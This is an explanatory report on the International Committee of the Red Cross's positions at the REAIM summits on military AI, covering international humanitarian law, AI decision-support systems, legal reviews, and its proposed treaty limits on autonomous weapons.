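# The ICRC's position at the REAIM summits on military AI

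## What are the REAIM summits, and what part has the ICRC taken in them?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international meetings about how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments host them, and companies, universities, campaign groups and international organisations also take part. Three have been held so far, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Each ended with a legally non-binding document that governments could endorse.

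The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took part in the first two. Whether it went to the third is uncertain.

### The ICRC and its mandate

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation, founded in Geneva in 1863, that visits prisoners of war, traces missing people and brings aid to people caught in armed conflict. It stays neutral so that it can work on all sides. It is legally a private Swiss association, but states have given it tasks by treaty. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, to which every state is a party, entitle it to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to offer its services to the warring parties. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which states helped to adopt, also give it the task of working for the faithful application of the law of war and preparing its development.

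That last task brings ICRC lawyers to meetings about new weapons. They can take part in REAIM because it is open to more than governments. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS* on the 2026 summit describe it as a platform for states, international organisations and experts from universities, business and civil society. A government that endorses a summit's final document, however, takes a political position on what its own armed forces should do, and the ICRC has no armed forces. The official list of endorsers in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) contains 45 states and no organisations.

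### The rules for attacks, and two kinds of military AI

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, protects people who are not fighting or have stopped fighting, and limits the weapons and methods that warring parties may use. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI state that IHL covers AI as it covers any other means of warfare, and name three rules that every use of force must meet.

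- **Distinction.** An attacker may aim at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not a block of flats where only families live.
- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Bringing down a crowded market hall to destroy one parked army truck would break this rule.
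- **Precautions.** An attacker must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes checking the target and choosing the means and the moment of attack. A commander who can destroy a bridge at night, when nobody is on it, and gain the same advantage should not do so at rush hour.

Discussions of these rules often concern two kinds of AI system. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. An AI decision-support system processes data and gives its results to a person, who then decides. According to *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska distinguished the two at the first summit by how output leads to action. The software in an autonomous weapon can act on its own output, whereas a decision-support system needs a human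 to turn its output into an attack.

Both are already in service. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a news report on the A Coruña summit, mentions Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters, and Maven Smart, Palantir's data-analysis software, which NATO uses. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, distinguished decision-support tools that improve a commander's picture of the battlefield, for instance by spotting objects in satellite images, from those that propose what to do next. He argued that people later in the process have a fair chance of catching an error in an image label, but much less chance of catching one when the machine has already picked the course of action.

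### Three summits

The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the summit to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that asked the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. The summit had a broader subject and a softer form than the proposed treaty. According to Vestner and François-Blouin's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, it was novel because it moved the international discussion from lethal autonomous weapons to military AI in general.

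The programme included plenaries, a meeting of ministers, 35 breakout sessions, an academic forum and product demonstrations by industry. Woodcock reports that over 2,000 people from 100 countries attended. According to Bloomberg's *Nations Debate AI on the Battlefield*, only a little more than 60 governments sent officials, including the United States and China. The outcome document was the Call to Action.

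South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. It included 47 breakout sessions and a ministerial roundtable that brought together over 90 states, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States and China attended again. The organisers did not invite Russia, for the second time, because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). The summit produced the Blueprint for Action.

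Spain invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries to the third summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Spanish foreign ministry's *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) gives more than 80 delegations, including international organisations, and more than 1,500 registered participants. Fewer people seem to have attended than registered. Ermert counted 1,200 participants, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), in the defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, gives "over 1,000". The outcome document was Pathways to Action.

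### The ICRC in The Hague

The fullest record of the ICRC's participation in any of these summits is Woodcock's report of a panel held on the first day of the first summit. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, organised the panel, which discussed decision-support systems. Neil Davison, senior scientific and policy adviser in the ICRC's legal division, was one of the four panellists. The report summarises the speakers rather than transcribing them, so it is good evidence of what Davison argued but weaker evidence of the exact words.

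Davison started from human control, arguing that it matters because legal obligations and ethical responsibilities in war fall on people, and control ties them to the result. Autonomous weapons reduce that control by design. With decision-support systems, people formally keep it, so the question is whether they still exercise judgement. Davison said that users should cross-check the machine's output against other information, and that they need time to deliberate and the facts required for a legal judgement about the particular attack. The armed force should also have tested the system and know its limits well enough for users to challenge its output. Where those conditions fail, the human becomes a spectator or a "rubber stamp" for decisions that end someone's life. Davison saw a tension here that good design does not remove, since developers build machine-learning tools precisely to take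 over tasks from people.

Davison then described three dangers for compliance with IHL, the first of which was the loss of human judgement. Software can detect that a person is carrying a weapon, or that a shape is a tank. But whether it is lawful to attack that person or tank at that moment depends on behaviour, nearby civilians and many other factors, and Davison held that nobody can code this judgement into a system. The software supplies a technical proxy, which should not be treated as the judgement itself.

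The second issue was speed. Armed forces value AI because it lets them decide faster than an opponent. Davison asked whether civilians gain anything from that speed, and whether the need for human judgement means that IHL in effect sets a speed limit. Davison did not present this as a finding of law, but if it is right, users of these systems would have to justify the speed that is one of the systems' selling points.

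The third danger was bias and the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its output. Davison gave the example of the practice of targeting men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. Those features alone are not a lawful basis for an attack. An algorithm that learns from this practice will continue to apply an unlawful rule.

Davison said that existing IHL already limits the use of decision-support systems, and left open whether states would need to add specific new limits. The ICRC's settled position was that autonomous weapons require new international rules. Davison noted that not every autonomous weapon uses AI, but said that AI makes the problem worse because it can make a weapon unpredictable, and that unpredictable weapons should be prohibited. Davison also asked for evidence of how armed forces were then using decision-support systems and how this affected people,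 and closed with the principle that legal decisions in war "cannot and must not be outsourced to software".

The other panellists did not fully agree. Klonowska thought "meaningful human control" a poor guide outside autonomous weapons. The phrase implies a human who stands apart from the machine and judges independently, but in practice nobody can separate the human's influence from the machine's. It also turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. This objection is strong against the slogan but weaker against Davison's argument, since time to deliberate and ability to question an output are also matters of degree. Pavlin disagreed more strongly. He preferred a standard way of analysing systems, modelled on aviation's, to new rules and regulations, which he expected to have loopholes and hold back development.

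An audience member then asked what a responsible army should do against an enemy with different ethics, and whether it might need "adjustable" ethics. Davison rejected the idea, saying that all states are parties to the Geneva Conventions and that the useful work is to build a common understanding of what those rules mean for AI, although the present state of diplomacy makes this hard.

The ICRC may also have made other appearances in The Hague. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, hosted a session there on autonomous weapons and compliance with IHL, a subject the ICRC works on, but its published account does not name the panellists (SIPRI, 2023).

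### The ICRC in Seoul

The main evidence about the ICRC's part in the Seoul summit is a speech given outside it. On 10 September 2024, the summit's second day, Balthasar Staehelin, head of the ICRC's regional delegation for East Asia, spoke at a ceremony at the War Memorial of Korea for the 75th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions. The South Korean foreign ministry, one of the two ministries running the summit, had helped to arrange the ceremony. Most of the speech, which the ICRC published as *Republic of Korea* (2024), dealt with the state of the Conventions in current wars, citing indiscriminate killing, ruined hospitals and ill-treated prisoners. Staehelin raised AI in the last of his four appeals to states and warring parties.

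In that appeal, Staehelin called on states to ensure that new military technology, in which he included AI, cyber operations and information warfare, complies strictly with IHL. He also asked for "new limits" on autonomous weapons, because without them such weapons might make life-and-death decisions with no human involved. Davison had made the same distinction nineteen months earlier, calling for compliance with existing law for military AI as a whole and new law for autonomous weapons.

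Staehelin then said the ICRC was "actively participating" in discussions at the summit across the city, so that policymakers would understand the humanitarian consequences of AI in armed conflict and take them into account. There is no reason to doubt this first-hand statement by a senior official, but in it he did not name the ICRC's delegates or say which sessions they joined or what they said there.

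Staehelin's figure for attendance at the summit, "more than 120 states", is harder to accept. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number at over 90 for the ministerial roundtable, and its *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) also gives "more than 90 countries" for the opening. Asia Business Daily's *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (2024) gives the most exact count, 1,952 delegates from 96 countries, including 38 ministers, vice-ministers or officials of similar rank. Its figure of 96 is safer to use than Staehelin's. He had used "more than 120" earlier in the same speech for the number of armed conflicts in the world, and may have repeated the number by mistake.

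The views of the ICRC's lawyers at the time are clearer than what they said in the sessions. Eleven days before the Seoul summit opened, the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, by ICRC legal adviser Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy (Zhou and Greipl, 2024). The article warned that decision-support systems could erode human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives and dignity, and called for urgent discussion of their use. Several sessions in Seoul offered room for that discussion, including ones on bias and compliance with IHL, on civilian protection and on legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, according to a recap by HCSS (2024), a think tank in The Hague. The recap names no ICRC speaker, but this is weak evidence that none spoke, because it lists only members of the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert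 body for which HCSS acts as secretariat.

### The ICRC and A Coruña

The programme for the third summit, *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published three days before the opening, does not mention the ICRC. However, it lists speakers without their employers, so it would not identify an ICRC official as one. The programme is also incomplete. The third plenary, on ethics and responsibility, lists no speakers, and four places in a session on regional consultations are marked "TBD".

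The programme is also an unreliable record of who took part. It lists defence minister Margarita Robles for the opening and foreign minister José Manuel Albares for the closing, but Revista Española de Defensa reported that bad weather kept both from those sessions. It does not list Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who addressed a high-level plenary according to the institute's own account, UNIDIR (2026).

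The accounts written afterwards do not show whether the ICRC attended. UNIDIR and the Spanish foreign ministry both report that international organisations were present, but neither lists them or mentions the ICRC. An ICRC delegation could have attended both days, or spoken in the third plenary, without being mentioned in any of these documents.

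## What does the ICRC say existing law already requires of military AI?

The ICRC holds that IHL already limits every use of AI in war, although no rule of IHL mentions the technology. It set out this view most fully in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of 11 April 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI and report on them. According to Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta's *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (2026), the process led to a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. The submission does not mention the REAIM summits but covers the same subject.

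### From the law to a human judgement

The ICRC accepts that IHL does not ban military AI as such, but notes that some existing bans still apply. A chemical weapon remains illegal even if software aims it, and so does any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target.

People bear the duty to obey IHL, as Davison said in The Hague. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) supports this on the grounds that states and armed groups are abstract entities that act only through people, and that Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, addresses some duties expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

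The ICRC concludes from this that a person must determine whether each attack is lawful and must answer for that decision. Sensors often cannot detect the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected from attack. One who steals to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts, though a camera could record the same scene in both cases.

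Some armed forces use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill or injure. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use this estimate as one source of information, but says the commander must still make the legal decision on whether the attack is proportionate.

The step from responsibility to personal judgement is the easiest to challenge. People often answer for work they have delegated. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for the course but does not recalculate what the navigation system shows. The Protocol's wording identifies who bears the duty, but not how much of the reasoning that person must do. The ICRC's response, in *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2025), is that these assessments depend on context and generally cannot be reduced to formulas or numbers. This is partly a claim about what software can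 do. It is convincing for judging an enemy's intentions or proportionality, but less so for recognising a tank. Better AI could weaken the claim further, but would not change who has to answer for the attack.

The ICRC calls its position a "human-centred approach", a term that covers both the people whom military AI may harm and the duties of the people who use it. The ICRC published a paper under that name in 2019, before the REAIM summits began. An ICRC official linked the approach to China's own "people-centred approach" to AI in the ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, written for a security forum in Beijing in 2023.

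In its submission, the ICRC leaves open whether decision-support systems need new law, as Davison did in The Hague. It writes that states can add legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures where necessary, and that the right form may differ between uses.

### How a person in charge can stop judging

According to Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, armed forces now use AI mainly for planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks. A person normally still approves each attack, but may become the "rubber stamp" that Davison warned of.

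One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question. The ICRC notes that pressure and stress make this tendency stronger, and both are common in war. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, adds to the problem because users may be unable to find out why the system produced an output. They then have little basis for disputing it.

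Poor data is another weakness. Information from one conflict may not fit the next, and opponents deliberately deceive each other. Even good training data can go out of date soon after fighting starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. For example, if a program has learned to recognise supply convoys by their length and hours of travel, it will miss the supplies when the enemy switches to single vans at midday. Retraining it on vans may then lead it to flag civilians who drive them.

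The ICRC also says that armed forces seem to be building datasets that help identify targets, but that it is unclear whether they invest as much in data about people and objects protected from attack. Data can also contain biases about age, gender, ethnicity or disability. SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* that such bias may affect compliance with distinction, proportionality and, above all, precautions.

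Errors can also compound when armed forces link several systems. The ICRC describes a chain in which one tool classifies objects in drone footage, another recommends a weapon for the target, and a third predicts how the enemy will respond. If each tool were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86% of the time. A mistake by the first tool is especially damaging because the other two then base their outputs on the wrong target.

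### Legal reviews

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds only states that have joined the Protocol, which the United States and Israel have not, but the ICRC regards such reviews as critical for every state.

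Article 36 does not obviously cover decision-support systems, because they are not weapons. The ICRC relies on the word "method". It treats AI inside a weapon as part of the means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use their weapons as part of the method. For example, a program might rank buildings for an artillery unit to shell. Lawyers approved the guns years ago, but the program changes which buildings the guns hit, and a review of the guns alone would miss this.

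The ICRC states the duty to review more strongly for some systems than for others. It writes that states "must" review a decision-support system that forms part of a weapon, or part of the process in which they expect to use one. It asks states to consider reviewing all decision-support systems involved in decisions to use force or to detain people, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". The softer wording suggests that the ICRC does not treat this wider duty as settled law.

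Reviewers must also consider how operators will use the system, because a tool that performs well in a laboratory might cause unlawful attacks if they are tired and accept whatever it proposes. States must update the review whenever forces use the system in a new way or a modification changes its function or effects. This could be a heavy burden on states if the software changes every few weeks.

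### The recommendations in the annex

The submission's annex contains 16 recommendations on decision-support systems. The ICRC calls these recommendations preliminary and addresses them partly to developers and partly to the armed forces that use the systems.

Developers should design screens that do not overwhelm users with information and that let them challenge an output. Users should be able to see how inputs led to the result, how much weight the system gave each dataset, and how recent the data are. The data should represent the place where forces will use the tool, including where civilians live and how they move.

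Testing should simulate an enemy who cheats and realistic civilian behavior, and it should measure how far users over-trust the system. Developers should test again when the intended use changes, when a modification alters the system's function or effects, or when the system performs worse than expected in the field. They should record the limits of their tests so that users know, for example, if a tool has worked only in simulation.

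Before deciding how to use a tool, armed forces should ask whether to use one. If they do, they should use it only for tasks they have tested and reviewed it for. Users need training in how the system fails and in their own tendency to trust it. They must check its output against all other reasonably available information and may not base a legal assessment on it alone. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", the old military practice of waiting to learn more before acting. In detention operations, it wants the authorities to stay in direct contact with detainees instead of managing them through software.

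After use, armed forces should review how reliable the output was, how people responded to it and what happened to civilians. If they find a problem, they should be able to suspend the system until they have corrected, retested and reviewed it. The ICRC names accountability as one of the annex's themes, but none of the 16 items deals with it separately. The annex instead includes it in the general principle that commanders and combatants answer for their legal assessments, and does not explain how to divide blame between a developer and a commander.

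The ICRC rules out two uses altogether:

- Decision-support tools must never form part of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The ICRC presents this as a clear case of a task for which such tools are unsuitable. In the ICRC's *Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025), it lists automation and AI among the developments that raise the risk of nuclear use.
- Their output must not feed directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. Otherwise a list that one program had drawn up could become a series of killings with no human decision in between.

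Only some of this is existing law. The duty to use all reasonably available information comes from the rule on precautions, but tactical patience is advice. The exclusion of autonomous attacks on people corresponds to a ban that the ICRC is still asking states to adopt. The annex is best read as a guide to staying within the law, with some added limits that the ICRC thinks wise.

### An invented example: from 60 targets to 600

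Suppose that an officer approves or rejects the targets that a decision-support tool proposes during a ten-hour shift. At first the tool proposes 60, which leaves ten minutes for each. After an upgrade it proposes 600, which leaves one minute. The officer used to spend the ten minutes like this:

| Task | Minutes | Rule it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Read the tool's proposal | 1 | None by itself |
| Compare it with recent images and other intelligence | 4 | Distinction |
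| Find out who is nearby and weigh the harm against the advantage | 3 | Proportionality |
| Consider another weapon, another hour or a warning | 2 | Precautions |

The officer now has time only to read the proposal. This makes distinction harder to apply, because the officer cannot check whether the soldiers seen in a house yesterday have left. To help judge proportionality, the tool may estimate civilian casualties, but the officer has no time to consider what destroying the house would gain that day. Failures of precaution are the hardest to notice, because the target may be genuine and the expected harm not excessive even when waiting until the street was empty would have saved several lives.

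Missed errors also grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose one proposal in 20 is wrong, so there are three errors per shift before the upgrade and 30 after it. With ten minutes per target, an officer who catches two errors in three misses one per shift. If the officer catches only one in ten at the faster pace, 27 get through.

Real systems can work at a far larger scale. Swissinfo (2024) relayed a news report that Lavender, a program developed by the Israeli army, had identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. An officer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 617 ten-hour shifts.

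IHL sets no minimum time per target and requires only precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. One minute may be enough for a warship on the open sea that the officer has tracked for days. The ICRC is firmest about attacks that forces plan in advance, when they have time to compare sources. Relying on one system's output alone is then unlikely to meet the legal standard. In the example, the army could restore the ten minutes by assigning ten officers or by limiting the tool to 60 proposals.

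### Does AI make attacks more precise?

Supporters of military AI argue that it spares civilians by making attacks more precise, and the ICRC accepts that careful use could do this. The ICRC FAQ of June 2026 and the submission both say that AI tools could gather online information about where civilians are and help commanders choose the weapon that would harm the fewest. The submission also mentions tools that track civilian populations and warn troops of their presence, or that recognise protective emblems such as the red cross.

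Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, was much more sceptical at the UN Security Council on 25 September 2025, in a speech published as *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*. She said that promoters of new weapons have always called them more humane. They presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. States later banned both. Droege added that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "the most widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians.

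The history is a good reason to distrust sales claims, but it cannot show how AI performs. The evidence from current wars is also hard to interpret, because heavy bombs, crowded cities and permissive orders could explain the destruction, and Droege did not compare these attacks with similar ones planned without AI. Her speech therefore casts doubt on the claim that AI makes attacks more precise, but does not disprove it.

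The ICRC's better argument is that AI cannot repair an unlawful targeting policy. Precision helps an attacker hit the chosen building, but it does not make that building a lawful target. If the policy is unlawful, as in Davison's example of targeting armed men of a certain age, a faster tool would only apply it to more people. Even when every attack is lawful, whether AI spares civilians depends on how many attacks it enables as well as the harm each one does. In a hypothetical comparison, 60 attacks that each kill two civilians cause 120 deaths, while 600 attacks with greater precision, which kill one civilian in every two strikes, cause 300.

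### Must a human trigger every weapon?

At the A Coruña summit, according to Ermert, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must trigger every weapon was outdated, even for today's conventional weapons. He also said regulation should define responsibility throughout the chain of command and the life of a system.

He was right about current practice. The ICRC (2026) acknowledges that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC requires the user to judge, before activating such a weapon, every strike it might carry out across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC does not demand that a person trigger each shot.

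For example, an officer may switch a ship's defensive gun to automatic mode when the surrounding sea and sky are clear of civilian traffic. The officer can switch it off and knows that only incoming missiles should trigger it. One decision may cover several shots because the officer can foresee what they will hit. The same officer could not foresee the targets of a weapon that spends a week searching a city for vehicles. The ICRC's standard therefore requires tight limits on targets, place and time. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people.

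Van der Vlugt's proposal to define responsibility along the whole chain is compatible with this, provided that somebody in the chain still makes the judgement before activation. Spoljaric (2026) also spoke of keeping hostilities within human control in *No weapon, technology or method of war*, her address to the Security Council as ICRC president on 24 November 2026. That is a broader demand than requiring a person to trigger every attack, which would not guarantee human control either. The officer with 600 targets personally approves each one but has no time to judge whether any of the attacks is lawful.

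## Why does the ICRC want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and what would it contain?

The ICRC wants a treaty because it thinks the general rules of IHL leave too much unsettled when no person chooses the target. It first voiced concern about autonomous weapons in 2011 and began asking states to agree on limits in 2015, but left open whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended new legally binding rules.

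### What existing law leaves open

After a person activates an autonomous weapon, it fires when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The ICRC therefore counts a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, but not a drone that flies itself to a target a person has picked.

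The lawfulness of an attack depends on the facts when the weapon strikes. A hotel may be a lawful target while troops sleep there and a protected civilian building once they leave. Someone who aims a missile at the hotel can check that day whether the troops are still there, but someone using an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement before activating it.

States also disagree about what the rules require. If a weapon can strike several times, some may count each strike as an attack, while others count the whole operation as one. They may also differ on whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or when it finds a target. The ICRC considers each engagement a separate attack that begins at activation, the last moment when a person can assess it. A state that treated a whole day's strikes as one attack might weigh civilian deaths in one village against a military gain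 in another. National legal reviews cannot settle these differences, because each state applies its own reading of the rules.

The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software replace human decisions about life and death. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Better sensors might weaken the ICRC's legal argument, but the ethical objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

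### The proposal of May 2021

The ICRC recommended two bans, and limits on every autonomous weapon that the bans do not cover:

1. **A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.** These are weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
2. **A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.** This covers weapons designed for that purpose and other weapons when forces use them in that way.
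3. **Limits on all others.** These would restrict:
   - the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships;
   - the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
   - the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects;
   - the way people and machines work together, so that a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

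The first ban largely spells out existing law, while the second, on autonomous weapons aimed at people, goes further. The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL, but it does not argue that IHL already outlaws all of them.

Most autonomous weapons now in service would remain legal under the proposed treaty. The ICRC wrote in a June 2026 advocacy paper that the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons". In 2021 it knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines.

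The ICRC wants to act early because it thinks bans work best before armies have the weapon. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, in both cases before anyone had used them on a battlefield. They first restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines only in 1997. Some military powers still refuse to give them up.

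### One munition with three settings

Suppose an army has a munition that circles over ten square kilometres for up to 30 minutes and dives on whatever matches its target profile.

If an army sets an autonomous munition to find tanks, the target's status is unlikely to change between launch and strike, because a tank is a military objective by nature. The ICRC's proposal would allow this use over open country that civilians have left, if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. It would not allow the army to leave a longer-lasting version over a town for two days. The commander must also know what else could set off the sensors. If civilian vehicles in the area are likely to do so, launching the munition is an indiscriminate attack under existing law. The army also could not switch the target profile to the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive, because civilians flee in similar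 ones.

**People.** The army now sets the munition to find people carrying rifles. The ICRC would ban this everywhere, however short the flight. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one raising it to fire may look alike to a sensor, and a wounded soldier can become protected within seconds. Even states disagree about some signals, such as a white flag, which France and Belgium regard as a sign of surrender and the United States and Canada as a request to talk. If an army used many such munitions at once, they might keep striking soldiers already wounded or surrendering. The ICRC warns that this could violate the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

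A weapon set to target tanks also kills people, because tanks have crews. The ICRC's proposed ban nevertheless depends on whether a person or an object triggers the weapon. The ICRC points out that states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, which shows that such a line is workable. But if it is wrong for a sensor to trigger a person's death, it is hard to see why it would be less wrong when the person is a tank driver rather than an infantryman. The legal argument supports the distinction better, because it is easier to judge in advance whether a tank is a lawful target than whether a person is.

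**Learning during use.** Finally, the army sets the munition to find tanks again, but lets it update its target profile in flight. It detects several tanks driving beside fuel lorries and starts attacking lorries. The commander could not have foreseen this at launch, so the munition falls under the first ban. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be illegal already. Legal reviews also could not keep up with a weapon that changes in flight.

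This would not rule out machine learning altogether. The munition might be allowed if it had learned to recognise tanks before the army bought it and could not change afterwards. The army would still have to "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain its effects, but the 2021 recommendations do not define "sufficiently".

### The case against a treaty

The most common objection is that IHL already covers these weapons. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), the United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with IHL. The United Kingdom has also argued that existing law is enough. The ICRC partly agrees, writing that a rigorous legal review should already lead states to many of the limits it proposes. But it argues that states disagree about the rest and that a treaty would give them a shared interpretation.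 This is a good answer on questions such as when an attack begins, but a weaker one on the ban on targeting people, because states also disagree about whether to make that new rule.

Another objection is that states have not agreed what an autonomous weapon is. In March 2023 officials in Geneva were still compiling the definitions that states used. A broad definition worries navies because it includes the guns that protect ships from missiles. The ICRC's proposal reduces this problem because it would not ban every weapon that meets the definition.

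Governments also fear that rivals would ignore a treaty. The ICRC acknowledges that this has been a problem with landmines, and proposes banning weapons before anyone depends on them. But autonomous weapons are harder to keep out of arsenals than blinding lasers. The ICRC notes that many remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous through a software upgrade or a change of doctrine. A state could therefore obey a treaty in peacetime and abandon it soon after a war began. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations do not include inspections.

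Armies also have a strong reason to want autonomy, because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remote-controlled drone. Jamming would also stop an operator from supervising an autonomous drone. In its later position paper, the ICRC deals with this by requiring that any weapon a user cannot switch off destroy or neutralise itself and have a backup mechanism that deactivates it.

Some states argue that autonomy could spare civilians. The United States made this argument to other governments in Geneva in 2018, citing munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. Others say that autonomous weapons would follow IHL better than people do. The ICRC replies that people use both autonomous and other weapons, so the comparison should be between people who pick a specific target and people who launch a weapon without knowing what it will hit, rather than between people and machines. It concludes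 that autonomy makes attacks less precise, and adds that armies can still use new technology to improve the aim of weapons whose targets a person chooses.

The ICRC makes the right comparison, but its conclusion does not always follow. A frightened soldier who fires at a shape in the dark also knows little about the target. Only evidence from comparable attacks could show whether soldiers or autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians.

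### The campaign for negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The ICRC has cited the first REAIM summit, held in The Hague, as a sign of support for moving faster towards a treaty. In a 2023 statement after a meeting of the CCW's expert group, it named REAIM among several events that had "demonstrated the appetite for political action", and urged states to open formal negotiations. This is one of the few direct comments the ICRC has made on the summits.

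On 5 October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to negotiate a treaty and conclude it by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross". Later that year the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's count of 164 states in favour is from the committee vote, and *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* gives 152 for the Assembly vote. The resolution stressed the urgent need to address the problem, a much weaker commitment than agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

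Negotiations had still not begun when Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was now "dangerously close" to crossing that line. In 2023 they had wanted a finished treaty by 2026, but this time they asked states to start negotiating one.

It is unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have already been used to target people directly. According to Al-Monitor (2026), experts knew of no confirmed case. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts. Both could be true if those drones attacked vehicles, or if nobody has confirmed what they hit.

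### What the ICRC asked for in August 2026

By the summer of 2026, the CCW's expert group had a draft report containing elements for a possible treaty. The ICRC called these elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It urged states to keep the draft's definition, its ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, its measures for human judgement and control, and its requirements for realistic testing.

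The ICRC also proposed two additions:

- a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target profile represents people;
- a rule restricting all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

The ICRC had already recommended the ban in 2021, and the ban's wording resembles the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. That year the ICRC had given the restriction on targets only as an example of a possible limit, but it now wanted a firm rule. Earlier drafts by the group's chair had included the restriction, but the July draft left it out.

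The ICRC also became firmer about human control. In March 2024 it said that this principle should guide a treaty even if the text did not expressly require it. By August 2026 it considered the draft's express requirement for human control essential.

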